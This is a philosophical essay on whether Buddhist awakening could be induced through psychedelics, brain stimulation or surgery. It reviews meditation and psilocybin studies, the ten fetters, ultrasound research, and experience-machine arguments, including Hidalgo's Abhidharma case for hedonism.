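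The evidence that Buddhists traditionally used psychedelics for insight is thin. Practitioners today drink a ritual liquid called amṛta, which contains herbs but is not psychoactive. Crowley argues it replaced a real drug, but Henkel, who is sympathetic, says little is known for sure and any original ingredients are lost. The American teacher Jack Kornfield told Tricycle that psychedelics appear "rarely, if at all" in the Buddhist tradition, and that there is no traditional Buddhist view of them. A recipe containing a poisonous plant doesn't show that people took it for insight, since tantric texts contain recipes for many purposes, including harming enemies.

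Sarbacker has firmer evidence that some Buddhists thought herbs could have extraordinary effects. The Indian philosopher Vasubandhu, who lived around the fourth or fifth century, lists five sources of supernormal powers: meditation, birth, mantras, herbs and karma. He seems to rank meditation highest. But having supernormal powers is not the same as being liberated. According to the texts, the Buddha's cousin Devadatta had them and used them to try to take over the monastic order.

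### Is the experience the same?

People who argue about psychedelics often conflate three claims: that a drug can produce an experience like a meditative one, that it can cause lasting change, and that it can end craving. The evidence is best for the first.

In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues (2019) tested psilocybin on experienced Buddhist meditators during a five-day silent Zen retreat in Switzerland. The participants followed a fifteen-hour daily schedule of sitting, walking and work. On the fourth morning, 20 of them took a capsule with about 22 milligrams of psilocybin, a fairly high dose, 19 took an identical-looking capsule of lactose, and both groups continued meditating.

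Nineteen of the 20 people on psilocybin had what the researchers counted as a strong mystical experience, compared with three of the 19 on a lactose placebo. The psilocybin group also rated their meditation that day as deeper and felt almost no anxiety. The three people who had strong mystical experiences on placebo described much the same unity and loss of self as the psilocybin group, but they had few visions and their thinking stayed clear.

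*Neural effects and phenomenology of nondual meditation and 5-MeO-DMT* compared a single Tibetan-trained lama's usual practice with a placebo and two doses of 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic whose effects last half an hour at most. His practice aims at awareness without a division between the person and what they are aware of. The practice and the low dose (5 milligrams) both brought timelessness, fewer thoughts and a weaker sense of his own life story. Electrical recordings of his brain also changed in similar ways, with stronger alpha rhythms and weaker gamma rhythms. But he had a clear recognition of the mind's nature only in meditation, and visual imagery only on the drug. At 12 milligrams, he lost touch with his senses and saw white light, and his gamma activity rose.

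So a larger dose did not take him further in the same direction as meditation. The findings come from one man, who knew both his tradition and what a psychedelic is supposed to do, but he could compare the states directly, which few people can.

The word "mystical" creates a difficulty for Buddhists because a person could score highly on the usual questionnaire for mystical experience without noticing that anything was impermanent or unsatisfactory. In *No Attainment, Nothing to Attain*, Hershock remarks that a telepathic conversation with a jaguar could easily qualify as mystical. *Secular Mysticism*, a 2026 article, traces the questionnaire to a 1962 experiment in which twenty divinity students took psilocybin or a placebo during a Good Friday service. Its categories include unity, sacredness and the feeling that an experience is beyond words, and they resemble those of the philosophers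 William James and Walter Stace.

### What is left months later?

Four months after the Swiss retreat, the psilocybin group reported more change than the placebo group, particularly in appreciating life, accepting themselves, accepting death and looking for meaning. Smigielski and colleagues also asked a friend or relative of almost every participant, and these observers noticed some of the same differences, though smaller ones.

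These friends and relatives make the result more convincing, but they had presumably heard about the retreat. The participants could probably tell which capsule they had taken, since psilocybin feels very different from a lactose placebo. They had answered an advertisement for a study of psilocybin and meditation, so those who felt nothing on the fourth day may have been disappointed.

A second retreat trial found fewer benefits. In *Meditating on psychedelics*, Meling, Egger and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 40 meditators either a placebo or DMT with harmine, a combination modelled on ayahuasca, during a three-day retreat. The drug group reported more mystical experience and insight, but the groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness or compassion. If a powerful experience reliably made people wiser and kinder, one would expect to see a difference on those measures.

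Practice may help the effects to last. *Examining the Potential Synergistic Effects Between Mindfulness Training and Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* describes the design of a 2018 trial in which Roland Griffiths, a psychopharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University (not the Griffiths who wrote *On Being Mindless*), tested this. All 75 participants meditated and kept a journal. One group took a tiny dose of psilocybin, and the other two took high doses with either moderate or extensive support. Six months later, both high-dose groups reported more gratitude, forgiveness and sense of purpose. The strength of the mystical experience and the amount of spiritual practice both predicted lasting change, so the drug was not the only factor.

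Griffiths's last major study was of religious professionals who had never taken a psychedelic. In *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (2025), Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues compared 13 people who had received two doses with 16 still waiting for theirs. The psilocybin group reported more positive changes in their religious practice and in their effectiveness as leaders. Of the 24 people who completed both sessions, 96 per cent later ranked one of them among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. Sixteen months after the second dose, 79 per cent said psilocybin had improved practices such as prayer or meditation.

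There are reasons to be careful with these figures. People on the waiting list knew they had not been given the drug, and the recruitment material mentioned "sacred experiences". An audit at Johns Hopkins found that two of the study's funders had also worked on it, and that the team had not properly disclosed or managed this conflict of interest. According to Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published*, Matthew Johnson, one of the study's authors, accused Griffiths of acting like a spiritual leader. The study also has little to do with Buddhists in particular, because about three-quarters of the participants were Christian. The journalist Michael Pollan mentions one Zen teacher who took part.

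Psilocybin can probably change how people see their lives for months, at least in people who want it to. There is still little research. *A Narrative Review of Meditation and Psychedelics* (Finan, 2026) found only sixteen studies that combined the two.

### Does craving end?

None of these trials tested whether a drug ends craving. The closest measure in the Swiss study was concern with worldly achievements, such as possessions and status. It fell somewhat more in the psilocybin group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A greater acceptance of death may mean less craving for existence, though a person can accept dying and still get furious over minor things.

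Better evidence comes from a 2022 addiction trial in which Michael Bogenschutz and colleagues gave 95 people with alcohol problems psychotherapy and two doses of either psilocybin or an antihistamine. Over the next eight months, the psilocybin group drank heavily on about 10 per cent of days and the other group on about 24 per cent. This suggests that a drug can weaken a particular craving for months, which we would have no reason to expect from an electrode that only produced pleasure.

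But craving in the Buddhist sense covers much more than alcohol, and a man who stops drinking may still crave praise. To test the Buddhist claim, researchers would have to see how people respond, months or years after taking the drug, when they lose something they want or get something they dislike. They would also have to check whether the change lasts without further doses, since an arahant's freedom from craving is supposed to be permanent.

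Even Washam and Hershock do not claim that the drug does this work. As a young man, Hershock had an experience of "one mind" on LSD in a New Haven cemetery, which led him towards meditation and Buddhism. He now thinks such experiences are at best provisional goals, and that their value depends on whether they change how a person relates to others.

### Bad trips and repeat trips

Smigielski and colleagues reported no adverse events, but they had screened applicants medically and psychologically and accepted only 40 of 202. Washam turns away nearly a fifth of applicants to her retreats. Elsewhere, people have been seriously harmed. Some have died at ayahuasca retreats in South America, including two teenagers, one apparently from a toxic allergic reaction. Psychedelics can also set off psychosis or, rarely, leave lasting disturbances of vision. Osto took enough cannabis to hallucinate and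 needed several months and professional help to recover.

Fear is common even in careful studies. Ruehle reports in *Psilocybin Elevates Spiritual Awareness* that nearly half of the clergy ranked a session among the most psychologically challenging experiences of their lives. Warner's last LSD trip was a night of terror that he felt would literally never end, and more than thirty years later he still disliked writing about it. Meditation can cause panic and psychosis too, but a meditator who becomes frightened can usually stop, while someone an hour into an LSD trip still has most of the day to go.

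Psychedelics seldom cause compulsive use like the button-pressing of Heath's patients, partly because a second dose the next day has much less effect. The Buddhist worry is that people will crave the experience rather than the drug. Jesse Maceo Vega-Frey, who teaches in Hawaii, told Tricycle that practitioners become attached to "marvelous states of being", even though wanting things to be different is what imprisons them. Lama Karma, an American teacher who is grateful for what ayahuasca did for him, has seen people go from one supposedly liberating experience to the next, telling all their friends that each one was life-changing.

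This is the same mistake as savouring absorption instead of examining it, and it isn't inevitable. Henkel took psychedelics in college, then trained at a monastery that forbids them. He obeyed the rule and didn't take them again for about twenty years.

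## Could awakening be induced by acting on the brain?

A psychedelic acts on much of the brain at once and wears off within a day. A device might act only on whatever changes when a person awakens, and make the change last. Whether anyone could build such a device depends partly on what kind of thing awakening is.

### States, traits and knowledge

Suppose a man is terrified of flying. A sedative that gets him through one flight changes his state for a few hours, while treatment that leaves him calm on every flight changes a trait. Knowing that the plane is safe is different from both, since many people know the accident statistics and are still afraid.

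Buddhists regard awakening as a lasting trait that comes from knowledge. In their view, hearing about impermanence or working it out by reasoning is not enough, because only direct understanding uproots craving. But treatment may calm a nervous flyer without teaching him anything new about aeroplanes. If so, perhaps something could also calm craving without teaching anyone about impermanence.

### The ten fetters

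Early texts describe awakening as the loss of ten fetters, habits of mind that bind a person to suffering and rebirth. People lose them in order over the four stages of awakening.

| Stage | What happens to the fetters |
|---|---|
| Stream-entry | Belief in a self, doubt, and attachment to rules and vows end |
| Once-returning | Sensual desire and ill will weaken |
| Non-returning | Sensual desire and ill will end |
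| Arahantship | Desire for life in the heavens of form, desire for life in the formless heavens, conceit, restlessness and ignorance end |

Conceit here means a lingering sense of "I am". A sick monk named Khemaka explained to some elders how it differs from believing in a self. He no longer took his body, his feelings or any other part of his experience to be a self, but a sense of "I am" still clung to them, like the smell of washing salts on a clean cloth. According to the discourse, he lost that sense too while explaining it.

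Each fetter is a disposition. A person in an excellent mood can still be prone to ill will, just as a glass on a shelf is still fragile. The Buddha spoke of a newborn baby's dormant greed to correct a monk who, according to the commentary, thought that people have a fetter only while it is active.

An hour without anger, in a scanner or while meditating, is poor evidence that ill will has gone. A physicist can tell that a glass is fragile without dropping it, but only because people have dropped many similar glasses. Likewise, a brain scan could show that someone had lost a fetter such as ill will if researchers had already compared people who had lost it with people who hadn't. To make that comparison, they would first need another way to identify the people who had lost it.

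### Who counts as awakened?

Early Buddhists were wary of claims to awakening. Monks were expelled for lying about their attainments, but not for honestly overestimating them. When King Pasenadi asked whether some passing ascetics were arahants, the Buddha said that a layman could hardly know, because learning someone's conduct requires living with them for a long time. The king then admitted that the ascetics were his own spies in disguise.

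Neuroscientists who want to study awakening need a way to tell who has attained it. Davis and Vago (2013) answer the question in their title, *Can enlightenment be traced to specific neural correlates, cognition, or behavior?*, with "No, and (a qualified) Yes". They say no because enlightenment is not one thing. Buddhist schools disagree about the goal, and some of the fiercest disputes are between closely related Burmese traditions, over which states are glimpses of nibbāna and which are only deep concentration. Even when a community agrees on that, its members can disagree about whether a particular person has attained the goal. Teachers therefore weigh a student's report against how long the student has practised, how they describe the experience and how they behave afterwards.

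The "qualified yes" applies to research that picks one tradition and looks for the specific changes that tradition describes. Davis and Vago cite a study of people trained by the American meditation teacher Shinzen Young, who teaches students to note "Gone" when an experience vanishes. Two reported a brief cessation in the scanner. Activity at the very front of the brain rose far more than it did when other meditators noticed something ordinary passing away. Davis and Vago call this a possible marker of what Young's students mean by "Gone", measured against one person's mind-wandering, rather than the neural correlate of cessation.

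The philosopher Evan Thompson is more sceptical. In *Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020), he argues that awakening is not a brain state that scientists could discover, because what counts as awakening depends on a community's concepts and practices. He has made a similar point about mindfulness by comparing it to good parenting. Good parenting requires a brain, but it would be a mistake to look for it in a brain scan, because it consists largely of what someone does with their children over many years.

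Thompson is persuasive about the word "awakening", which different communities apply to different people, but less so about the individual fetters. Whether a man loses his temper when a neighbour insults him doesn't depend on what his community calls it, and something in his brain presumably explains his reaction.

*Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* defines awakening, without favouring any tradition, as a lasting change in how experience is organised that holds across situations. Awakened people identify less with their thoughts, judge themselves less, react differently to emotion and experience time differently. They may pass through many of the same states as everyone else but spend less time in those where thoughts seem solid and personal. This is a weaker standard than abandoning the fetters, because someone who seldom got angry might meet it, whereas a non-returner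 is incapable of ill will.

The same article finds some evidence that experienced meditators' brains differ even when they are not meditating, mainly in the default mode network, a group of regions that is active when people's minds wander or they think about themselves. But none of the researchers had independently established that any of these meditators was awakened. The article also warns that a weaker sense of self can be an illness, as in depersonalisation disorder, which leaves people feeling detached from themselves, distressed and emotionally numb. A device that only weakened the sense of self might produce either result.

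### Ultrasound for meditators

The most direct attempt to help meditators by acting on the brain comes from Young and the neuroscientist Jay Sanguinetti at the University of Arizona. They focus ultrasound through the skull onto the posterior cingulate cortex, a hub of the default mode network. Their target is equanimity, which *Enhancing Equanimity With Noninvasive Brain Stimulation* (Lord, Allen and colleagues) defines as an open and nonreactive attitude to all sensory experience. Young told Tricycle that they are "democratizing enlightenment". In the same interview he said, "We're not replacing enlightenment," and described the device as a way to get past obstacles to meditation.

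Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues (2024), in *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network*, tested ultrasound on 30 healthy people, mostly students, with an average age of about 20. Half received five half-minute bursts, and for the other half a researcher held an unplugged device against the head. Connections within the default mode network weakened only in the first group, but when the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference. Mindfulness scores rose by about nine points with real ultrasound and five with the fake, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

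People who had received real ultrasound agreed more strongly with "I lost all sense of ego". This is weak evidence of a step towards losing the first fetter, because only three of the 21 statements showed a difference, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. Eleven of the 15 people in the real group also guessed that they had received real ultrasound, compared with three in the other group. About an hour after the ultrasound, everyone said they were back to normal. Lord and colleagues suspect that the ultrasound was too weak, and they may be right. The study was small, and they designed it to show that the method was feasible.

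The posterior cingulate may not be the best target. In *Facilitating Meditation with Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, Cain, Brandmeyer and colleagues (2024) applied ultrasound to three places in the brains of ten experienced meditators, and also gave them a sham version, all in separate sessions. Only stimulation of the caudate nucleus made meditation feel deeper, and it also slowed the heart and improved mood. José Delgado's patient became cheerful and sang when Delgado stimulated his caudate, so part of the effect may be that the meditators felt good.

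More recent studies have combined ultrasound with meditation training. *Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound* (Ehmann, Lord and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 28 experienced meditators received two sessions of ultrasound during a ten-day silent retreat. They reported more equanimity and concentration on the days with ultrasound, and some had a cathartic release of emotion. Their questionnaire scores for trait mindfulness also rose. But the study had no sham treatment or long-term follow-up, and ten days of silence could raise those scores without ultrasound.

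*Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation* (Lord, Lord and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 24 beginners, is the best-designed of these studies. Over two weeks of training, real ultrasound made the default mode network more separate from a network involved in deliberate control, a pattern usually found in people who have meditated for years. The change predicted greater acceptance and more time spent meditating voluntarily. If larger trials confirm this, the device may help mainly by getting people to practise, which fits Lord's description of it to Tu in Scientific American as "training wheels for the mind".

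Meditators can also learn to quieten the posterior cingulate by watching its activity on a screen, a method called neurofeedback. *Meditation and neurofeedback*, a 2026 review, reports that experienced meditators associate this reduced activity with effortless awareness, but none of the studies of experienced meditators followed them up afterwards. Research on neurofeedback and ultrasound has not come close to testing for awakening. To do that, researchers would need to find out whether people still got angry, jealous or greedy after they stopped using the device, preferably by asking those who live with them.

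### Nobody earns it

The case that awakening could be induced starts from the Buddhist premise that there is no self. If so, nobody can deserve awakening, and it happens when its conditions are present. The Buddha describes a series of steps that runs from good conduct through freedom from regret, joy, calm and concentration to knowledge and liberation. He says that a person at one step does not have to will the next one, because it follows naturally.

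The conditions for awakening can come together with very little effort. A wanderer named Bāhiya stopped the Buddha on his alms round, heard a few sentences about treating what is seen as merely seen, and immediately became an arahant. The Buddha's voice reached Bāhiya as vibrations in the air that changed his brain, and ultrasound is also vibration, at a pitch too high to hear.

Young's account of equanimity makes induction even more plausible. He told Tricycle that on the basic Buddhist model, "All you have to do is stop doing something to be OK." If so, a device would only need to interrupt the grasping.

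James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, has applied this kind of thinking to character. In a 2013 article on using neurotechnologies to develop virtues, he considers how drugs or devices might support each of the qualities that Buddhists try to perfect, such as generosity, patience and equanimity. He doesn't recommend permanent bliss. He has also argued that moral enhancement requires several virtues at once, since strengthening one alone can backfire. For example, someone who became more patient but no braver might put up with a bully for longer.

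The argument from no-self answers the objection that an induced awakening would be undeserved, but it doesn't show that any cause can produce awakening. The Buddha's series names particular conditions, and Bāhiya understood what he heard, whereas ultrasound carries no teaching to understand. Suppressing a mistake also doesn't correct it. If the part of a pupil's brain that does addition were switched off, he would stop getting the sum wrong but still wouldn't know the answer.

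Ethics and concentration are part of awakening as well as steps towards it. The eightfold path includes right speech and right action, and the texts describe an arahant as incapable of deliberately killing or stealing. If a device made a thief serene but the thief went on stealing, it would therefore not have produced awakening. This doesn't rule out a device, but a successful one would have to change how people treat each other as well as how they feel.

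### What the Dalai Lama offered to accept

The Dalai Lama's offer to be the first patient is the best-known Buddhist statement in favour of a device. Taylor's student essay *Wireheading* (2012) opens with the popular version, in which the electrode must carry no risk and must not impair "intelligence and the critical mind". In the eyewitness account in *Scientific American*, the Dalai Lama attaches neither condition to the electrode, though he probably would have wanted both.

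He was only partly joking, because he raised the idea again five years later. The Office of the Dalai Lama's *His Holiness the Dalai Lama Discusses the Mind and Brain* (2010) reports that in Japan he asked the brain scientist Kenichiro Mogi whether surgeons might one day remove the part of the brain that causes attachment and anger, "without training the mind". Mogi mentioned lobotomy and said that nobody had yet found such a part.

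Later in the same event, the Dalai Lama said that the ultimate source of suffering is ignorance, and that people reverse a wrong view by investigating reality. The surgery he had asked about would remove attachment and anger but not ignorance. He may have thought it would bring relief but leave the main task undone. At the 2005 meeting, though, he had said that the jolt would spare him hours of daily meditation, which suggests that he expected it to achieve at least some of what meditation does.

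### Craving removed, nothing learned

The surgery that the Dalai Lama described is close to the imaginary procedure that removes craving without giving understanding. Brain damage can do something similar to a single craving. In 2007 Nasir Naqvi and colleagues described a man who had smoked about forty cigarettes a day until a stroke damaged his insula. He quit at once and said his body had forgotten the urge to smoke, though he had learned nothing about why he smoked. Doctors are now trying to do this deliberately, and UVA Research News' *New, Noninvasive Options Show Promise for Treating Substance Use* (2026) describes promising but preliminary research on using focused ultrasound and vagus nerve stimulation to reduce drug cravings.

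Buddhists would expect craving to return after it was removed. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses in the Pali Canon, compares craving to a felled tree that sprouts again because its roots are intact. If ignorance sustains craving, a patient who still mistakes passing things for lasting ones should soon crave them again. This is an empirical objection, and it could be true of every real operation. But the imaginary procedure permanently breaks the link between feeling and craving, so craving would not return.

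Another worry is that the procedure might also remove useful motivation, as blocking dopamine would. Buddhists distinguish craving from the wish to help someone, so they can't say that the two are inseparable, only that separating them surgically would be hard. The smoker at least shows that a person can lose one strong urge without losing all the others.

Suppose an operation removes all of a woman's craving. She enjoys dinner with her friends and doesn't need their praise. When her back aches, she rests it without resentment. According to the third noble truth, suffering ends when craving ends completely, so she no longer suffers. She still feels bodily pain, as the Buddha did after his awakening.

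Her condition, however, doesn't fit the usual order of the fetters. She has lost sensual desire and ill will, like a non-returner, but she still believes in a permanent self, which even a stream-enterer no longer does. The texts also distinguish two kinds of liberation, and she has at most the liberation of mind that comes when lust fades, not the liberation by wisdom that comes when ignorance fades.

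Her ignorance may not make her suffer, but it could still harm others. If she builds a house on a crumbling cliff, assuming the cliff will always be there, she will be calm when it falls into the sea, but her children may suffer. She could also help others become free by the same route only by referring them to the surgeon. A Mahāyāna Buddhist would take this limitation seriously, although such referrals might free more people than most sermons do.

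Removing craving would end nearly everything Buddhists mean by suffering, if the change were permanent and left other motives intact. It would not be awakening, because Sāriputta's definition of nibbāna also includes the destruction of delusion. Anyone who wants to stop suffering would have good reason to accept the operation. The Buddhist reasons for wanting more than that have to do with truth and other people.

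For some beings, relief without insight may be the most that is possible. In the comments on *High Tech Jainism* (Pearce, 2014), a reader objects that suffering comes from the mistaken belief that self and other are separate, which no filter on the senses can correct. Pearce replies that some meditators can apparently detach themselves from pain, but that most people and all other animals cannot. A pig, for example, will never understand impermanence, and if changing its brain were the only way to relieve its distress, its lack of understanding would be no reason to withhold the treatment.

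### Insight from a machine

Induced insight would supply the understanding that the woman on the cliff lacked. But it is unclear whether a machine can give a person understanding or only the feeling of having understood.

Suppose a pill makes a student certain that there are infinitely many prime numbers. His belief is true, but he has no grounds for it, and a different pill could make him equally certain of the opposite. Now suppose a pill clears his head so that he can follow Euclid's proof. He can check each step and explain it to a friend, and it no longer matters that a pill helped him.

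The brain can produce a feeling of certainty without grounds. Some people with epilepsy have ecstatic seizures in which everything seems clear and all doubt disappears. In 2013 Fabienne Picard and colleagues reported that they had brought on one patient's blissful feeling by stimulating the front of her insula. Doubt is one of the ten fetters, so a device that produced such certainty might seem to remove one. But the feeling passes with the seizure, and while it lasts the patient has no more reason to be certain than before.

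A device for induced insight would have to work like the second pill. It might steady a person's attention enough for them to notice that each feeling arises and passes, and that they can't find an owner for it. The insight would then be grounded in the person's own experience, as it is for meditators. A Buddhist who accepts a quiet forest as a legitimate aid to this insight would struggle to explain why reducing activity in the posterior cingulate is not one. By definition, the imaginary device brings about the same direct understanding as meditation and ends craving as a result, so it produces awakening. Other objections, such as that the person didn't agree to it, are separate from whether it produces awakening.

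### A duplicate of an arahant

Someone might still object that real insight needs a history of practice. A 1987 thought experiment by the American philosopher Donald Davidson can be adapted to test this. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical copy of him. Davidson believed the copy would have no thoughts, because its words had never been connected to anything in the world. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept.

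Suppose the lightning copies an arahant instead. If the mind depends entirely on the body, the copy reacts to an insult or a toothache exactly as the original would, so she has no craving and doesn't suffer from either. Learning that lightning created her shouldn't distress her either. Her memories of thirty years in a monastery are false, since she is four seconds old, but they don't make her deluded in the sense that matters for awakening. A later Pali text, the *Milindapañha*, allows that an arahant can be ignorant of ordinary facts, such as someone's name or which road to take.

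It is harder to say whether she has insight, because she never made the observations that justified the original's understanding. But insight is about experience in general, including her own, so she has grounds for it as soon as she attends to a sound and notices it fade. Even if knowledge requires a history of observation, she could acquire enough of one within a few breaths.

Thompson's comparison with parenting shows what the copy does lack. A copy of a good mother has all her patience and skill but no children. Similarly, the copy of the arahant has no teacher or students and has made no vows. These differences are real, but she can acquire what she lacks, and none of it bears on whether she suffers.

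Traditional Buddhists can reject the thought experiment's assumption that a perfect copy of an arahant's body would have an awakened mind. The Dalai Lama told his audience in Japan that a subtle kind of consciousness might affect the brain, and if he is right, the copy might have an unawakened mind, or none. For anyone who thinks the mind depends on the brain, though, the copy shows that awakening doesn't require having meditated. An engineer would still have to find out which features of the arahant's brain to reproduce. To check the result, the engineer would need to live with the patient for a long time, as the Buddha advised King Pasenadi to do.

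## Do Buddhists reject the experience machine, and why?

The copied arahant remembers thirty years in a monastery where she has never been, and her false memories do her no harm. Most Western philosophers think a life of false experiences would be a poor one, however pleasant it felt. They usually argue from a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974).

Nozick's machine keeps a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and gives them whatever experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They pick two years of experiences from a large library, wake briefly to pick two more years, and go back in. While in the tank, they believe everything is really happening.

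Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, and neither kind nor unkind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Unlike the imaginary implant for permanent pleasure, the machine deceives its user. Someone in the tank who believes they have written a novel is happy about a book that doesn't exist, while someone with the implant can know exactly why they feel good.

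### What the surveys show

Most people refuse at first. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports a 2014 study by Dan Weijers in which only 16 per cent of 79 people would plug in to Nozick's original machine. Philosophers were no keener in a 2020 survey, where 13 per cent of the 1,642 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards entering and 77 per cent leaned the other way (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

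If people refuse the experience machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it on learning that they are already inside. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine this situation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when they knew nothing about their real life. That fell to 13 per cent if they were really in a maximum security prison, and was 50 per cent if they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard thinks people are biased towards whatever life they already have, a view he still defends in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025). But only 24 students considered each version, and some may have been unwilling to lose everyone they knew.

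Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. This time 54.5 per cent of 82 people said the machine would be best for him. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point rise to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the two lives. Only the last change deals purely with the status quo, so attachment to it probably explains some of the refusals but far from all of them.

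Rowland then made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for the stranger. This shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much, because choosing it didn't mean giving up any happiness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, even someone who strongly suspects that only pleasure matters should choose reality when no pleasure is lost.

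The same article describes a study in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without changing how a person perceives the world. Acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill is much closer to a pleasure implant than the machine is, so Nozick's argument is weaker against wireheading than people often assume.

These figures don't show what is good for anyone. Bramble argues in *The Experience Machine* (2016) that Nozick needs only the judgement that plugging in is not best for a person, which could be correct even if fear or habit affects what people would choose. But fear and habit may affect that judgement too. The surveys best fit Rowland's suggestion that many people value both pleasure and reality, and would give up some of one for enough of the other. Buddhists have their own reason to distrust a preference for whatever one already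 has, because it looks a lot like clinging.

### Why Buddhists cannot borrow Nozick's reasons

Nozick's first two reasons are about being a real agent with a real character. Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self behind a person's actions, and they think wanting to be one causes much suffering. His third reason assumes that people outside the tank are in contact with reality. Buddhists hold that ordinary people already misperceive the world, because they mistake passing things for lasting ones and impersonal things for "me" or "mine".

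Buddhists should also dispute the claim that a man in the tank is an "indeterminate blob". He still has his underlying tendencies to greed and aversion, and he would lose his temper if the program sent him a rude waiter, so he has a definite character. Likewise, the Buddha identified karma with intention, and a woman who gives bread to a simulated beggar intends to be generous, even though she feeds nobody.

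### A Buddhist argument for hedonism

Javier Hidalgo argues in *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare* that the Buddhist Abhidharma tradition not only undermines Nozick's reasons but also implies that hedonism is true. Abhidharma scholars organised the Buddha's teaching into a system and analysed the world into simple, momentary elements called dharmas, such as a particular patch of red or a particular feeling of warmth.

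Vasubandhu, one of these scholars, observed that when someone smashes a pitcher, nothing remains that we would think of as a pitcher. He concluded that pitchers exist only conventionally, as a useful way of grouping other things. A dharma has no parts, so it exists ultimately. Hidalgo builds on this in five steps:

1. Only dharmas ultimately exist.
2. Something can be good in itself for a person only if it ultimately exists.
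3. So only dharmas can be good in themselves.
4. The only dharma that is plausibly good in itself is pleasant feeling.
5. So pleasant feeling is the only thing good in itself.

Hidalgo supports the second step with an account of conventional truth. He says that "My car's engine light is on" is conventionally true because accepting it leads to successful practice, since the mechanic fixes the car and its owner can drive to work. But a practice is successful if it makes people better off. Using conventional truth to explain what makes people better off would therefore be circular, so the explanation must refer to what ultimately exists.

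This rules out most rivals to pleasure. Friendship requires persons, who are composite. Knowledge is a complex state, and a satisfied desire involves both a person and what they desire. Some philosophers think a life that gets better is worth more than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total happiness. Hidalgo replies that a life is a whole, and wholes do not ultimately exist.

He then argues that wanting to be a real agent gives nobody a reason to stay out of the machine. It is like wanting the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees, because nothing could satisfy the wish inside the machine or outside it. We can usefully think of ourselves as agents, but we can do that in the machine too. The Buddhist route to contact with reality is introspection and philosophical reflection, and both are also possible there.

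Hidalgo claims that Abhidharma scholars accepted premises that lead to hedonism, whether or not they noticed, but not that ancient Buddhists were hedonists.

### Does the argument work?

Many Buddhists reject the first premise. Nāgārjuna, the founder of the Madhyamaka school of Mahāyāna philosophy, argued that dharmas too exist only conventionally. If he was right, pleasure fails Hidalgo's test along with friendship, and the test no longer supports hedonism.

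The second premise depends on one account of conventional truth among several, as Hidalgo acknowledges. A statement might instead count as conventionally true because it fits the evidence and makes good predictions. A doctor who says a tumour is growing can be right even if nobody is better off for hearing it.

Another difficulty is that if persons do not ultimately exist, "pleasure is good for Anna" cannot be an ultimate truth. Hidalgo could instead say that pleasure is good whoever feels it. But then he would no longer have shown what is best for the person who plugs in, and other people's pain would count as much as Anna's pleasure.

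The fourth premise is the weakest, and Hidalgo admits that he has no conclusive argument for it. He argues by elimination. Bare perception, for example, doesn't seem good in itself, and neither does volition. To show that pleasure is different, he imagines an evildoer who implants a device that flattens all of a person's feelings but lets them carry on with their projects and look after their children. Almost everyone would agree that the victim has lost something.

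The same test applies to other elements. Suppose a device removes a mother's compassion but leaves her as cheerful as before. Her children are well cared for, but she no longer minds what happens to them. Many people would say that she has lost something too. A hedonist can reply that these people are really thinking of the children. But Hidalgo relies on intuition to show that pleasure is good, so he needs a reason to ignore intuition when it favours compassion.

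Abhidharma scholars do call compassion and non-delusion wholesome. Hidalgo replies that "wholesome" may mean only "useful", because the scholars also call fear of wrongdoing wholesome, and it is valuable only because it prevents harm. He is probably right about fear, but this doesn't show that non-delusion is also merely useful.

Another candidate is nibbāna itself, which Theravāda scholars consider the only unconditioned dharma. In their view it ultimately exists, and it is not a feeling. Hidalgo could reply that nibbāna benefits nobody until a mind encounters it, and that an encounter is composite. The Sautrāntikas denied that nibbāna is a thing at all, so they avoid this problem and the argument suits them best.

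Finally, the argument requires pleasure to be simple, which Derek Parfit doubted. He could find no quality common to quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. Hidalgo replies that there are many pleasant tones, as there are many colours, and that we group them together because the way each one feels makes it good. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes "pleasure" a label for any feeling that is good in itself, which may include feelings that hedonists did not have in mind.

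The implant that flattens feeling is good evidence that pleasure is worth something in itself. Hidalgo has not shown that nothing else is.

### Texts that take no side

Other scholars doubt that Buddhism implies any particular theory of well-being. Hidalgo quotes Christopher Gowans, who thinks Buddhists said much about well-being but little that amounts to a philosophy of it. Gowans believes their views probably conflict with the theory that well-being is getting what one wants, but fit most others, including those that list several goods such as friendship and knowledge. Framarin and Harris think even a desire theory could fit if it counts only desires that come from knowledge rather than ignorance.

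Framarin and Harris also consider the argument that hedonism is the simplest reading, since the texts call the cycle of rebirth painful and urge people to escape it. They compare the texts to a conversation between two doctors about a patient's pain. One doctor thinks pain is bad in itself, and the other thinks it is bad because patients want it to stop. Both use the same words and prescribe the same treatment, so an eavesdropper could not tell which doctor held which view. Buddhist writers may likewise never have needed to choose between the two views.

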